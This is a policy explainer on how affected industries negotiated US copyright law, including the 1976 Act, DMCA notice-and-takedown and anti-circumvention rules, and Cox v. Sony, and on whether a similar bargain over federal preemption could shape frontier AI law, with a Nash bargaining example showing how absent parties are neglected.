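# Negotiated stakeholder bargains in technology legislation as a model for frontier AI law

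## What is a negotiated stakeholder bargain, and why is it proposed for frontier AI?

A stakeholder bargain is a law negotiated by the organized groups it affects. Under pressure from legislators, these groups write most of the text, and the legislature then enacts it largely as agreed. The United States has written copyright law this way for over a century. Publishers, composers, film studios, broadcasters and others negotiated the Copyright Act of 1976 among themselves, and much of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 came about the same way. Since 2025, a few writers on AI policy have proposed a similar deal for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI companies would accept some federal safety duties, and in return Congress would override some of the AI laws that states have passed or might pass.

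### How a bargain proceeds

In *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (1987), law professor Jessica Litman reconstructed the procedure from the official record of the 1976 Copyright Act, which took twenty-one years to negotiate. By her account, members of Congress prompted the negotiations by telling groups that asked for changes to talk to their opponents.

Jukeboxes show how this worked. Under the old law their operators paid composers nothing, and at hearings in 1965 the two sides were far apart. Representative Emanuel Celler, the bill's sponsor, suggested that if the operators refused to negotiate, Congress should make them fully liable for the music they played. His committee sent its lawyer to Chicago to sound out the operators. The two sides accepted a capped royalty in principle but could not agree on the amount, so in April 1967, with the House already debating the bill,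 the committee's chairman called them together and demanded a figure. They settled on eight dollars per jukebox per year. According to Litman, neither the Register of Copyrights (the official who heads the Copyright Office) nor any member of the subcommittee would have designed that rule, but they supported it because the parties did.

Celler's threat was a large part of why the jukebox operators negotiated. A party's outside option is what it gets if no agreement is reached, and the better that option is, the more the party can demand. The operators' outside option was free music, so they had no reason to negotiate until a legislator put it in doubt.

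Trades usually involved more than two sides. *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (Litman, 1989) describes copyright talks in the early twentieth century in which authors would concede something to film producers only if organized labor conceded something to the authors, and labor in turn wanted something from publishers. Once the parties reach such a deal, legislators have good reason to leave it alone. In the spring of 1988, a House subcommittee repeatedly scheduled a drafting session on a satellite television bill and cancelled it each time because the television networks and the satellite carriers had not yet agreed. The subcommittee acted only after the networks and carriers reached a compromise in July, which it wrote into the bill. Litman concludes that the working question in copyright had long since become "is this a bill that current stakeholders agree on?"

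These linked concessions also make the text hard to amend. In 1965 the Motion Picture Association told Congress that it could live with a compromise on authors' rights to recover copyrights they had signed away, but would strongly oppose any change to its disadvantage. Over the next ten years several witnesses asked for changes. Successive Registers of Copyrights advised against them, and Congress enacted the provisions essentially as they stood. Each clause had been agreed in exchange for another, so anyone who wanted to change one needed, in practice, the consent of the parties who had made concessions to get it, though none of them had a legal veto.

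### Other ways to write the law

Most statutes involve deals and brokering, but Litman thinks the copyright talks were different from vigorous lobbying. In ordinary lobbying, a legislator has a draft, interest groups press for changes to it, and the legislator chooses among them. In the copyright talks, the groups pressed each other, in meetings that Congress funded, supervised and put on the record. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 is closer to ordinary lobbying. Senator Scott Wiener wrote a demanding frontier AI bill, much of the industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

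A legislature can also hand the drafting to people with no stake in the result, or a smaller one. Congress did this once in modern copyright law, when it took its 1980 amendment on computer software from a commission of experts. Newsom similarly commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy after his veto. The report appeared in June 2025, three months before he signed a lighter law by the same senator. Statutes often mix these approaches, as that sequence suggests.

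The remaining route is delegation, in which Congress sets the aims and an agency with its own technical staff writes the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a strong example, with licensing powers and two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. An attorney proposed an agency for copyright in the 1980s but found almost no support, partly because of worries about regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry steers law or regulators toward its own interests and away from the public's. In *AI Federalism*, Charlie Bullock (2025) says a licensing regime for frontier AI modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's is probably a bad idea. Interest groups can lobby an agency as well as a legislature, but delegation does require someone in government to understand the subject.

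### The terms of frontier AI law

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, including six state bills and the European Union's code of practice. According to CSIS, American bills usually define the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, and often add a test of training cost or developer revenue. All of them address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with minimal human control. Most also address the loss of human control over AI. They count only very large harms, with thresholds of roughly 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

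The central duty in nearly all of these laws is to write and publish a safety framework, a document in which the developer says which severe risks it tests for and how it will reduce them. The published version is often redacted. Because the developer writes the framework, it largely sets its own standard.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can order it explicitly, or courts can infer it where federal regulation is so pervasive that it occupies a whole field. Even then, it seldom covers every aspect of a technology. Bullock notes that courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants but left many other state laws on those plants in force. The alternative is a federal floor, a minimum standard that leaves states free to set stricter rules.

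Much of the bargaining over AI is about whether federal law should set a floor or preempt state law. A company that wants one rulebook gains little from a floor, because all fifty states can still add their own requirements. Someone who thinks the federal standard is too weak loses most under preemption, because no state can then strengthen it. Congress has sometimes chosen an arrangement between the two. When it standardized food labels, it let states enforce the federal rules but not change them. When it took over the regulation of vehicle emissions, it let only California seek permission to set its own standards.

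### Why bargain at all?

The most familiar argument for negotiated bargains is that the affected parties know the subject best. Litman criticizes the copyright process but grants that it brought in the real experts, who would have to run their businesses under the resulting law. The engineers who train frontier models likewise know things about testing them that no legislative staff knows. But Litman cautions that Congress has managed to write tax law, which is at least as complicated as copyright. Congress never gave copyright the staff or the time, so the belief that members could not understand it may have been self-fulfilling. The government already has some expertise in AI. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for national security risks and has agreements to evaluate models from five leading developers before release.

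Agreement also gets bills passed. Almost any change to a complicated statute hurts some legislator's constituents. If the losing party accepts compensation elsewhere in the bill, the opposition goes away. This matters a great deal in the US Senate, where a minority can block most bills by filibuster. By Bullock's count, Republicans who wanted to preempt state AI laws in late 2025 needed seven Democratic votes. They tried twice that year without offering a meaningful federal standard in exchange, and failed both times, as Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* recounts. On the first occasion, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the measure out. By June 2026, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom had argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise even with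 all three branches of government involved.

In the states, similarly, CSIS found that the most demanding frontier AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This supports the claim that agreed bills pass, but the pattern would look the same if companies could block any bill that burdened them heavily.

Supporters also expect agreed rules to be easier to comply with, since the parties will not agree to what they cannot do. This is plausible for the parties, though a rule may be easy to follow because it requires little. It is less plausible for everyone else. The 1976 act was so long and technical that, in Litman's account, the public mostly followed its own sense of what the rules ought to be, and copyright owners complained that they could not enforce their rights.

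### When Congress acts, and what the parties might trade

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from aviation to genetically modified food. They concluded that federal regulation is most likely when supporters of regulation can make a deal with an industry that fears multiplying state rules more than any single federal one. The best time is after conflicting state laws have begun to spread but before they are entrenched.

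The clearest case is car makers, which opposed California's emission limits in the early 1960s, then argued that California was special and other states didn't need to copy it. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own rules. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode state standards in 1967, except California's. Food manufacturers also came to support federal labels after many states considered labeling bills in the late 1980s.

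The finding rests on a small number of cases, most of which ended in a statute, so it is little help in judging how often the same conditions produced no law. It is also not evidence that the resulting laws were good. In one case, Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a far weaker federal standard that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Vermont's rule was poor, and they may be right, but the same mechanism would work just as well against a good rule.

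In September 2025 they judged that the favorable moment for AI had not yet arrived. States had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow, and only Colorado had put broad duties on developers. Since then, California and New York have enacted frontier AI laws, and Illinois has approved one. These three are similar, though, so companies face less conflict between them than one might expect from their number.

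In the autumn of 2025, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, drafted a trade in *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Developers that spend enough on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Developers with enough users would have to publish a "model specification", a document describing how they intend their models to behave, including any changes they make for children. The two thresholds would cover different firms. Ball's examples are Character.AI, which has a popular companion chatbot but probably a modest research budget, and Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily and plans no product until it has built superintelligence.

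In return, states could pass no new laws for three years that target AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws, including the common law of liability, would still apply to AI. The bar on state laws has a sunset, meaning it expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while the federal duties would be permanent. Ball argues that nobody yet knows what the right rules are, that many early state laws could do lasting damage, and that disclosure would be a small burden because most frontier developers already write such documents.

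About a week later, Anton Leicht backed the idea in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, but objected that Ball's terms would mostly write California's existing law into federal law. Safety advocates, he argued, would not break with their allies for something they already had. They would need at least light testing before deployment, or some minimal regulation of the developers as companies. In return, industry would get preemption that reached well beyond frontier safety.

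Leicht argues that the two camps should settle now because both are about to lose influence. As voters pay more attention to AI, they worry about jobs and children, and politicians will respond with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. Meanwhile, a pro-industry political fund with an initial $100 million could frighten members of Congress away from safety groups. Leicht also wants the camps to settle quietly. Organizations with few coalition ties would open the talks, and the more committed ones would voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill.

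Bullock, who thinks Ball's draft is a good starting point, argues that preemption should reach about as far as the federal duties that come with it. Leicht's deal requires preemption to reach further than those duties, because the extra preemption is what industry would get in return. The disagreement has continued over the bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, published in June 2026, which pairs frontier safety duties with three years of preemption.

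### Two objections

Future competitors threaten everyone negotiating a bargain but cannot take part in it, so the negotiators have good reason to write rules that favor themselves. Litman found that negotiated copyright laws left later disputes to be fought under rules biased toward the status quo. The AI companies most likely to take part in negotiations already publish safety frameworks and have the staff to do so. Even CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, which favors an industry-led standards body like the one for the electricity grid, expects valid concerns about capture and lax standards. However, thresholds based on computing power and revenue exempt small firms entirely from most of these AI laws, so the objection that bargains favor existing companies needs evidence.

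A bargain may also ignore a risk if its likely victims have no negotiator with a reason to trade other gains for reducing it. In *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium*, Tushnet (2026) summarizes Litman's account of copyright law, in which the groups that organized and showed up got exceptions and the interests of those that did not were ignored. Most of the people an engineered pathogen would kill do not belong to a trade association. Leicht's plan would have safety organizations negotiate for them, but these organizations have no product to withhold and no royalties to give up. They can only offer to stop helping the coalition that has so far blocked preemption, and Leicht expects their influence in that coalition to shrink.

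## How did affected industries come to write American copyright law, and whom did they leave out?

For most of the twentieth century, American copyright law rested on a 1909 statute that Congress repeatedly failed to replace. It came closest in January 1931, when the House passed a complete revision, but the bill died in the Senate because of a filibuster over another matter (Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026, *A Brief History of Copyright Revision*). Abraham Kaminstein, Register of Copyrights in the 1960s, blamed the failures on how many groups had a stake in the law and how sharply they disagreed. So the Copyright Office set out to settle as many disputes as it could before a new bill reached a congressional hearing. That effort eventually led to the Copyright Act of 1976.

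### The first draft

The Office began much as an expert commission would. From 1955 it used money from Congress to produce more than thirty studies, many of which surveyed foreign law, and it then published recommendations in 1961 and a draft bill in 1963. According to Tushnet's notes from a Berkeley symposium in April 2026, Litman said the Office had wanted to do this early drafting at some distance from the copyright bar, the lawyers who represent publishers, studios and other copyright businesses. The bar hated the result. Digital Law Online's *Copyright Law and Practice* also records "considerable adverse criticism and opposition" to both the report and the draft. The Office started again, and this time it encouraged the groups to negotiate the substance, and often the wording, with each other.

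Litman's 1987 article gives a slightly different account, in which the Copyright Office planned for compromise from the beginning and told its advisory panel that the 1961 recommendations were only a way to start the discussion. The panel grew to more than a hundred people. In both accounts, few of the recommendations survived the meetings and even fewer became law.

The copyright lawyer Jonathan Band (2026) shows in *The 1976 Act Could Have Been Very Different* that the Copyright Office wanted to help authors who sell their rights before anyone knows what a work is worth. Its 93-word draft provision ended every such sale after twenty-five years, automatically and regardless of the contract. Under the 1,093-word section that Congress enacted, authors must wait at least thirty-five years and then get through a series of procedural hurdles, which Band thinks neutralized the provision to the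 benefit of publishers and music labels.

The rules on damages also shifted in copyright owners' favor. Courts can award "statutory damages", a sum within a fixed range that an owner can claim without proving a loss. The Copyright Office first proposed a ceiling of $10,000 per lawsuit. After fierce lobbying from the copyright bar, it changed this to $10,000 per work infringed, and today the ceiling is $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. A company that handles thousands of works, as internet companies do, can therefore face ruinous damages.

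Users did better on fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed use of a work for purposes such as criticism and teaching. The Office had considered leaving it out of the statute. Its 1963 draft instead listed four factors for courts to weigh, and the final act kept them with fairly small changes.

### Broad rights and narrow exceptions

The groups agreed on the act's basic structure well before they settled most of the details. Under the 1909 act, the owner of a song could control public performances only if they were for profit, and in 1961 the Register proposed to keep that limit. Industry representatives objected strongly. By Litman's account, the Office then replaced the general limit with a list of specific exemptions. Much of the act follows this pattern. Copyright owners got rights broad enough to cover any use of their works, including uses nobody had invented yet, and each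 group of users with enough bargaining power got an exemption suited to its needs.

Some of these exemptions took years to negotiate. After hearings in 1965, a House subcommittee drafted a compromise on cable television, but the cable operators, broadcasters and copyright owners all rejected it. More talks failed. In 1971 the chairman of the Senate subcommittee brought in the Federal Communications Commission and a White House office, which forced the parties into the "consensus agreement". Many remained unhappy with it, perhaps because they felt coerced. They kept negotiating until the cable and film industries produced their own proposal, which Congress enacted.

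Teachers wanted a broad exemption for nonprofit copying, which authors and publishers fought. The two sides eventually agreed on the wording of the fair use section but still disagreed about what it meant. Congress enacted the section anyway, and the House committee printed the parties' letters and their guidelines for classroom copying in its report.

Congress also enacted at least one deal on a provision that the Copyright Office and the Departments of Justice, State and Commerce opposed. This "manufacturing clause" required publishers to print American authors' books in the United States. The House and Senate subcommittees saw little to justify it in principle, but publishers and book manufacturers agreed on a version in 1968. The Register of Copyrights reluctantly recommended that version, and it became law.

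Litman's main criticism is that nobody in the talks spoke for the companies that would build later technologies. In her 1989 article, she found that the 1909 and 1976 acts had aged in similar ways. An exception written around a particular machine or practice loses its value when that machine or practice changes, while a right that covers every use also covers new ones. Groups that had bargained for exceptions returned to Congress for quick repairs, while newcomers ran into legal barriers.

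In the 1970s, for example, a federal commission issued guidelines on copying for interlibrary loans, and Barbara Ringer, then Register of Copyrights, expected them to be updated every five years. Cooper and colleagues note that they never have been. Libraries now rely partly on fair use, a much more general exception to copyright.

### Promises that nobody could enforce

More recently, Litman has asked whether the groups that did take part got what they bargained for. It seems that authors often did not. The 1965 compromise let authors recover their copyrights, but existing adaptations, such as recordings of a song, could still be used. The negotiators apparently all believed that once a songwriter recovered a copyright, a music publisher between the songwriter and the record company would lose its share of the income.

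The statute did not make clear whether publishers could keep collecting royalties from old recordings after songwriters reclaimed their songs. Publishers argued that they could, and in *Mills Music v. Snyder* (1985) the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Litman points out that neither the majority nor the dissent could cite evidence that any member of Congress had ever considered the question.

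In her 2026 remarks, Litman called this a broken promise. But nothing the publishers' negotiators promised in 1965 could legally bind their companies years later, and the people who had to keep the promises were not the people who made them. Any stakeholder bargain that depends on how the parties behave afterwards has this weakness. If legislators did not write the text, their debates may not show what it was for, and judges may give little weight to what the negotiators thought. Litman added that Congress has since amended the act more than seventy times, mostly with little attention to what the original language meant.

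### A more favorable reading

Peter Menell, a Berkeley law professor who spoke on the same panel, thinks the process worked better than this. He describes steady research and review by the Copyright Office, rather than the discarded draft and fresh start that Litman sees, and says the Office's proposal mostly survived the nine years that followed in Congress. He also argues that Hollywood did not get everything it wanted. The act gave record companies no right to payment when radio stations played their recordings, because the stations and other users successfully opposed one. Cable operators did well. Libraries and teachers did tolerably on fair use, though scientific publishers blocked more generous photocopying rules.

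Ringer, who by one estimate drafted about three-quarters of the act's text, believed it had shifted the law from publishers toward authors. Federal protection now began when an author wrote something down, rather than when a publisher issued it, so authors held a copyright before they signed a contract. That was a real gain for authors, even if Band is right about what happened to their power to cancel the contract later.

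Menell and Litman agree on most of the facts. They disagree mainly about whom to count, since nearly all of Menell's examples are groups that organized and took part. Menell himself asked the panel how lawmakers could take account of people whose industries did not exist yet. Litman noted in a 1987 article that the negotiators included not only wealthy industries but also many groups that could not afford lobbyists and made no campaign contributions.

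Those left out of the negotiations did not always lose, either. The negotiators worried about home copying but regarded it as an annoyance, and they wrote no rule on when a company is liable for infringement by its customers. The courts therefore had to decide the question when film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, and Sony won. Litman thinks it won partly because a ruling against it would have made it pay statutory damages for every customer's infringement. The same question arose again with the internet.

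### The bargain of 1998

In September 1995, members of both houses introduced bills, based on a Clinton administration proposal, to adapt copyright to digital networks. Copyright owners claimed that every copy made inside a computer, however brief, required their permission. Litman explained in *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act at 22* (2020), her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, that under that rule, if someone emailed an infringing file, the operator of every computer that relayed it would be liable, even though none of them could have known what was in it. Telephone and internet companies would not accept this, and the bills stalled.

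Two events in 1996 then changed what each side could demand. Metalitz (2020), former counsel to the copyright owners' coalition, described them from that side in *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act at 22*. In Section 230, Congress gave online services broad immunity for what their users post, but copyright owners got their own claims excluded. In December, negotiators in Geneva adopted two treaties that required member countries to outlaw the bypassing of digital locks. The treaties did not require countries to limit the liability of online services, but copyright owners badly wanted Congress to implement them. Telephone companies and other service providers could therefore hold up the implementing bill until they got some of the protection that Section 230 had denied them.

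By 1997 Congress had one proposal to implement the treaties and another to limit service providers' liability. According to Litman, its members refused to enact either without the other. That left both sides with a poor alternative to a deal, much as Celler's threat had left the jukebox operators. Without a deal, copyright owners would get no law on digital locks, and service providers would risk being held liable in court.

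The parties still had not agreed by September 1997, when Senator Orrin Hatch, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, and Senator Patrick Leahy, its senior Democrat, urged them at a hearing to settle by the end of the year. When the parties missed that deadline, Hatch called them into talks based on his own draft, which lasted from January to April 1998. Representative Bob Goodlatte also led negotiating sessions in the House.

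*On the Enactment of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (Damich, 2020) is an account of the Senate talks by Hatch's chief counsel on intellectual property. Damich recalls that copyright owners opened with the same claim to every copy and described futuristic forms of infringement. Service providers compared themselves to telephone companies, which transmit calls without knowing what is in them. Later they offered to take down infringing material if its owner notified them, but Hatch would not accept this as their only duty. He also asked both sides to set aside the futuristic scenarios and discuss what the internet already did: email, temporary copies called caches, storage and links. This made it easier to agree, but it also meant that they wrote detailed rules for the internet of 1998.

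The hardest question was what a service should do about infringement that nobody had reported. Copyright owners wanted services to monitor their users, and services wanted to wait for notices. The parties considered wording from "obvious" infringement to activity "suggestive" of it, and settled on "apparent" after considerable pressure from Hatch. They also argued at length over how fast a service must respond. A fixed deadline might have become a minimum or a maximum, so they required services to act "expeditiously".

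Metalitz named the main participants in his written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *First DMCA Hearing Questions*. The regional telephone companies, known as the "Baby Bells", took a leading role for the service providers. Many of the large online companies that the law now affects most did not yet exist. Individual creators and small businesses were represented only by some of the organizations in the copyright owners' coalition.

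Damich remembers educational institutions as probably the most influential group after the two main sides, but they did not get an immediate exemption for distance teaching. Leahy and Kohl (1998) told the Senate that the Copyright Office held separate talks among educators, libraries and copyright owners. These led to a provision requiring the Office to make recommendations to Congress within six months.

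Ordinary users had no comparable representative. In *Digital Copyright*, Litman (2006) complained that nobody was asking citizens whether they accepted the bargain, and that their elected representatives could not evaluate it for them. She was not a neutral observer, because she had worked with a coalition that campaigned on these issues. Damich, who worked for Senator Hatch, says Hatch always had the public good in mind when reviewing the compromises.

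The House passed its version of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on August 4, 1998 "under suspension of the rules" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Section-by-Section Analysis of H.R. 2281*, 1998). That procedure allows no floor amendments. The act became law in October.

### How notice and takedown works

Section 512 of the copyright statute gives online services a safe harbor, which protects them from liability if they meet stated conditions. When a service stores files for its users, a copyright owner who believes one of the files infringes its rights can send the service a notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that it has authority to complain. The service then blocks the file and notifies the user who posted it. That user can ask for the file back by sending a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury. Senator John Ashcroft insisted on adding the counter-notice.

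A service that follows the procedure is not liable to the copyright owner or to the user, even if the complaint has no merit, so it does not need to work out who is right. But it loses the safe harbor if it knew about the infringement, or knew facts that made it apparent, and did nothing. It also loses the safe harbor if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must cut off repeat infringers, but it has no duty to monitor its users.

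Both negotiating parties gained from this. Copyright owners could get files removed quickly without a lawsuit, and services no longer had to fear bankruptcy over their users' files. If a complaint is mistaken, much of the burden falls on the user, who loses access to the file and has to object, though the law allows the victim of a bad-faith notice to sue for damages.

### Digital locks and the three-yearly exemptions

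Section 1201 bans bypassing digital locks, which are software that limits access to a work or prevents copying. The ban applies whether or not the person intends to infringe copyright. The section also bans making or offering products or services designed to break such locks.

Members of Congress pressed copyright owners to accept an exception for fair use, and the owners refused. They argued that they needed control over access to prevent massive infringement that they could hardly detect. Congress found this persuasive but wanted a safeguard, so it added a rulemaking every three years. People who use copyrighted works can ask the Librarian of Congress for an exemption by showing that the ban interferes with lawful uses of a particular class of works. In practice, the Copyright Office handles most of the rulemaking.

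The exemption process gave people who had missed the 1998 negotiations a way to seek relief later, which the 1976 act had mostly failed to do. But they have to make their own case, and any exemption they win expires after three years, although the Copyright Office has since simplified renewal for exemptions that nobody seriously opposes. The exemptions also do not cover tools. Litman gives the example of readers who cannot use ordinary print. The Librarian of Congress has repeatedly allowed them to break the locks on e-books so that reading software will work, but has no power to let anyone sell them a program that breaks the locks.

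The ban also spread to products that had little to do with the negotiations. As manufacturers put software into ordinary goods, they found they could use section 1201 against competitors. Makers of garage door openers, printer cartridges, vehicles and medical devices have invoked it to discourage compatible parts or independent repairs. Metalitz accepts that Congress may not have foreseen how common such software would become. Litman thinks it absurd that the owner of a broken tractor should have to petition the Librarian of Congress before fixing it.

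### Did the bargain work?

The two witnesses disagreed about whether section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks, had worked. Metalitz called it largely a success. He said it had given copyright owners the confidence to put their works online, so the public had more works to choose from, in more formats and at a wider range of prices. Litman said the ban had a negligible effect on piracy, since tools for breaking locks were widely available and some owners had stopped using locks because they were not worth the cost.

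Neither of them measured the law's effect, and works might have moved online without it. Litman also gives a reason to doubt that bargaining parties know their own interests. Film studios and record labels kept their products off the internet while they waited for better digital locks. By the time they offered much online, Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook controlled access to customers and could set the terms. Copyright owners had won nearly all the legal protection they asked for on locks, and relying on it may have weakened them.

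Both witnesses agreed that notice and takedown was being used on a larger scale than it was designed for. The negotiators had imagined people at a copyright company writing to people at an online service about individual files. Google reported about 75 million takedown notices in February 2019, according to a question from the Senate Judiciary Committee. No staff could read that many, so the larger companies on both sides turned to software, which makes mistakes. Litman cites work by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, among others, as evidence that excessive, mistaken and false claims are widespread. When the media company Viacom sued YouTube, it emerged that Viacom's own employees had uploaded some of the clips in the lawsuit to promote its programs.

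Even a correct notice may achieve little, because users can repost the same file within moments. Metalitz therefore considers the system efficient at processing notices but ineffective at removing infringing material. He thinks section 1201 lasted better because its prohibitions are general, while section 512 details a specific technological environment. In 2026, Shira Perlmutter, who has led the Copyright Office, similarly found the 1998 law's technology-specific obligations less durable as business models changed, according to Tushnet's *Commemorating 50 Years of the 1976 Copyright Act, Stanford Law School* (2026).

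The witnesses disagreed about whether courts had kept to the deal. Metalitz said some judges had almost read the duty to act on "apparent" infringement out of the statute, giving services nearly the rule they had first proposed, under which they could wait for notices. Litman replied, in effect, that courts had followed the text carefully and respected the balance Congress struck. She considered the safe harbors still essential because email, cloud storage and social media would be infeasible without them. Damich also thought the act had held up over time, though he supported reviewing it.

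One part of the bargain clearly failed. Congress expected copyright owners and services to work together to develop "standard technical measures" for identifying and protecting works, but by 2020 they had not agreed on any. Metalitz attributes this to the fact that services already had their protection and gained little by cooperating further. As with the songwriters' royalties, one party had counted on the other to behave well later, but the law gave the other party no strong reason to do so.

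Small creators and services face two problems: they cannot afford automated systems, and the largest companies increasingly replace the statutory procedure with private agreements. The Copyright Office began a study of section 512 in 2015 and received more than 90,000 comments. Many small services and independent artists said they had to rely on people to read and send notices. Some were comfortable with the existing procedure and feared that a revised one would suit them less.

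Still, a bargain does not always neglect those who are absent, as section 512 shows. Many of the companies that gained most from it did not exist in 1998, but they needed the same protection as the telephone companies, and the safe harbor covered them because the negotiators defined it by what a service does. Artists and ordinary users were also absent, and on many points no negotiator shared their interests. How well a bargain serves an absent party seems to depend a good deal on whether someone at the table wants the same thing.

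### Cox v. Sony

The Supreme Court has since changed the value of the 1998 bargain. Sony Music and other copyright owners had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the Court ruled unanimously for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* explains that a company must intend its customers' infringement to be liable for it. An owner can show intent by proving that the company encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Providing a general service while knowing that some customers will misuse it is not enough.

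Copyright owners argued that such a narrow rule would leave the safe harbor with no purpose. Mintz (2026) reports that the Court squarely rejected this argument. According to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026), the Court reasoned that section 512 gives services a defense and does not itself make them liable. A provider that ignores the section's conditions loses the defense, but a copyright owner must still prove infringement under the ordinary rules. According to Sterne Kessler, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority had gone further than it needed to. She would have left room for claims that a company had aided and abetted infringement.

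The effects came quickly. On April 6 the Court vacated a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas internet provider (JD Supra, *ISPs Off the Hook*, 2026). The safe harbor still offers some extra protection, and Perkins Coie expects most services to keep meeting the conditions for it (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, 2026). But providers accepted those conditions in 1998 largely because they feared court rulings against them. Internet providers now have much less to fear, so they have less reason to disconnect repeat infringers or otherwise help copyright owners.

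Copyright owners had fought in 1996 to keep these claims under judge-made law, which the courts narrowed thirty years later. They would probably have to go back to Congress to recover what they lost. Litman predicted in her 2020 testimony that any revision of the safe harbors would almost certainly come from another negotiation among the affected interests. She told the senators that large copyright owners and large services could look after themselves, and asked them to protect the small services and independent authors who could not.

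## Why would a bargain ignore people who are not part of it?

Litman's plea for small services and independent authors assumed that the large companies would not look after them. In a standard model of bargaining, the parties neglect outsiders even when they are all competent and honest.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash described two parties choosing among a range of possible agreements. Each party has a known outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal. A party's gain is how much better the deal is for it than that option. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains.

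Nash chose this rule because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The parties never pass up a deal that both would prefer. Parties in identical positions gain equally. The units each party uses to measure its gains don't affect the outcome. And if the parties would pick a deal from a list, they would still pick it after other deals were removed. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the first condition can be replaced by a simpler one, that each party gains from the deal, without changing the result. None of these conditions refers to anyone else, so a deal can be efficient for the two negotiators and terrible for a third person.

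### A worked example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, industry and a consumer group are negotiating a safety law with two parts. The first covers a risk that the group cares about, such as fraud, and s is how strict that part is. The second covers a risk that the group does not bear, such as an accident that would hurt people abroad, and t is the amount of precaution against it.

Each unit of s or t costs industry 1. Without a deal, industry expects to lose 6 to lawsuits and other laws, so its gain from a deal is 6 − s − t. The group values each unit of s at 1 and each unit of t at w. It would get 2 without a deal, so its gain is s + wt − 2. Nash's solution maximizes

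(6 − s − t) × (s + wt − 2)

If w = 0, the group puts no value on t. Any precaution then reduces industry's gain without adding to the group's, so the parties set t at 0. If s is 3, the gains are 3 and 1, and their product is 3. If s is 4, the gains are 2 and 2, and the product is 4. If s is 5, the product falls back to 3. The parties settle on s = 4 because it gives the largest product.

Suppose a legislator now threatens industry with something much worse, so that industry would lose 10 without a deal. The product is now largest at s = 6, where it is 4 × 4. The law is 50% stricter on fraud, but t is still 0. A stronger threat makes a law stricter only on matters that someone in the negotiation values. Celler's threat to the jukebox operators got composers a royalty because composers were there to ask for one.

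Suppose also that the people abroad would value each unit of t at 3. A unit costs industry only 1, so precaution would be well worth having. But the formula doesn't include the value to people abroad, so the deal would be the same even if they valued each unit at 300.

Precaution enters the deal only when w exceeds 1, because the group could instead ask for another unit of s, which is worth 1 to the group and burdens industry equally. So a group with w = 0.5 uses all its bargaining power on fraud, even though it cares about the people abroad. With w = 2, it would ask only for precaution, and the parties would settle on t = 3.5 and s = 0.

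That switch is sudden because the arithmetic is simple. A real group would probably care less about further rules on fraud once it had strong ones, and might then ask for some of each. But a group that put no value on t would still never ask for it.

Adding a negotiator for the people abroad would help them but leave the consumer group worse off. If that negotiator would get nothing without a deal, and the consumer group still puts no value on t, the three-way version of the original formula gives t of about 1.3 and s of about 3.3. Without the third party, s was 4, so the consumer group has a reason not to invite anyone else.

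### Who gets a negotiator

The model takes the list of parties as given. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) tried to explain why some groups are on the list and others are not. If a lobby wins lower prices for consumers, every consumer benefits, including those who gave the lobby nothing. One person's contribution makes no noticeable difference in a large group, so a self-interested member will not pay, even if all the members agree on the goal. Olson compared this to inflation, where everyone might gain if everyone spent less, but nobody cuts their own spending to hold down prices.

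A few large companies can organize more easily, because one company's share of the benefit may justify paying for a lobbyist. Large groups usually need some way to compel members to pay, or a benefit that only members receive. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, offers its members clubs, companionship and group insurance. In Olson's view, its political power is a by-product of those services. He called groups with no such advantage "forgotten groups", and his examples include migrant farm workers, taxpayers and consumers.

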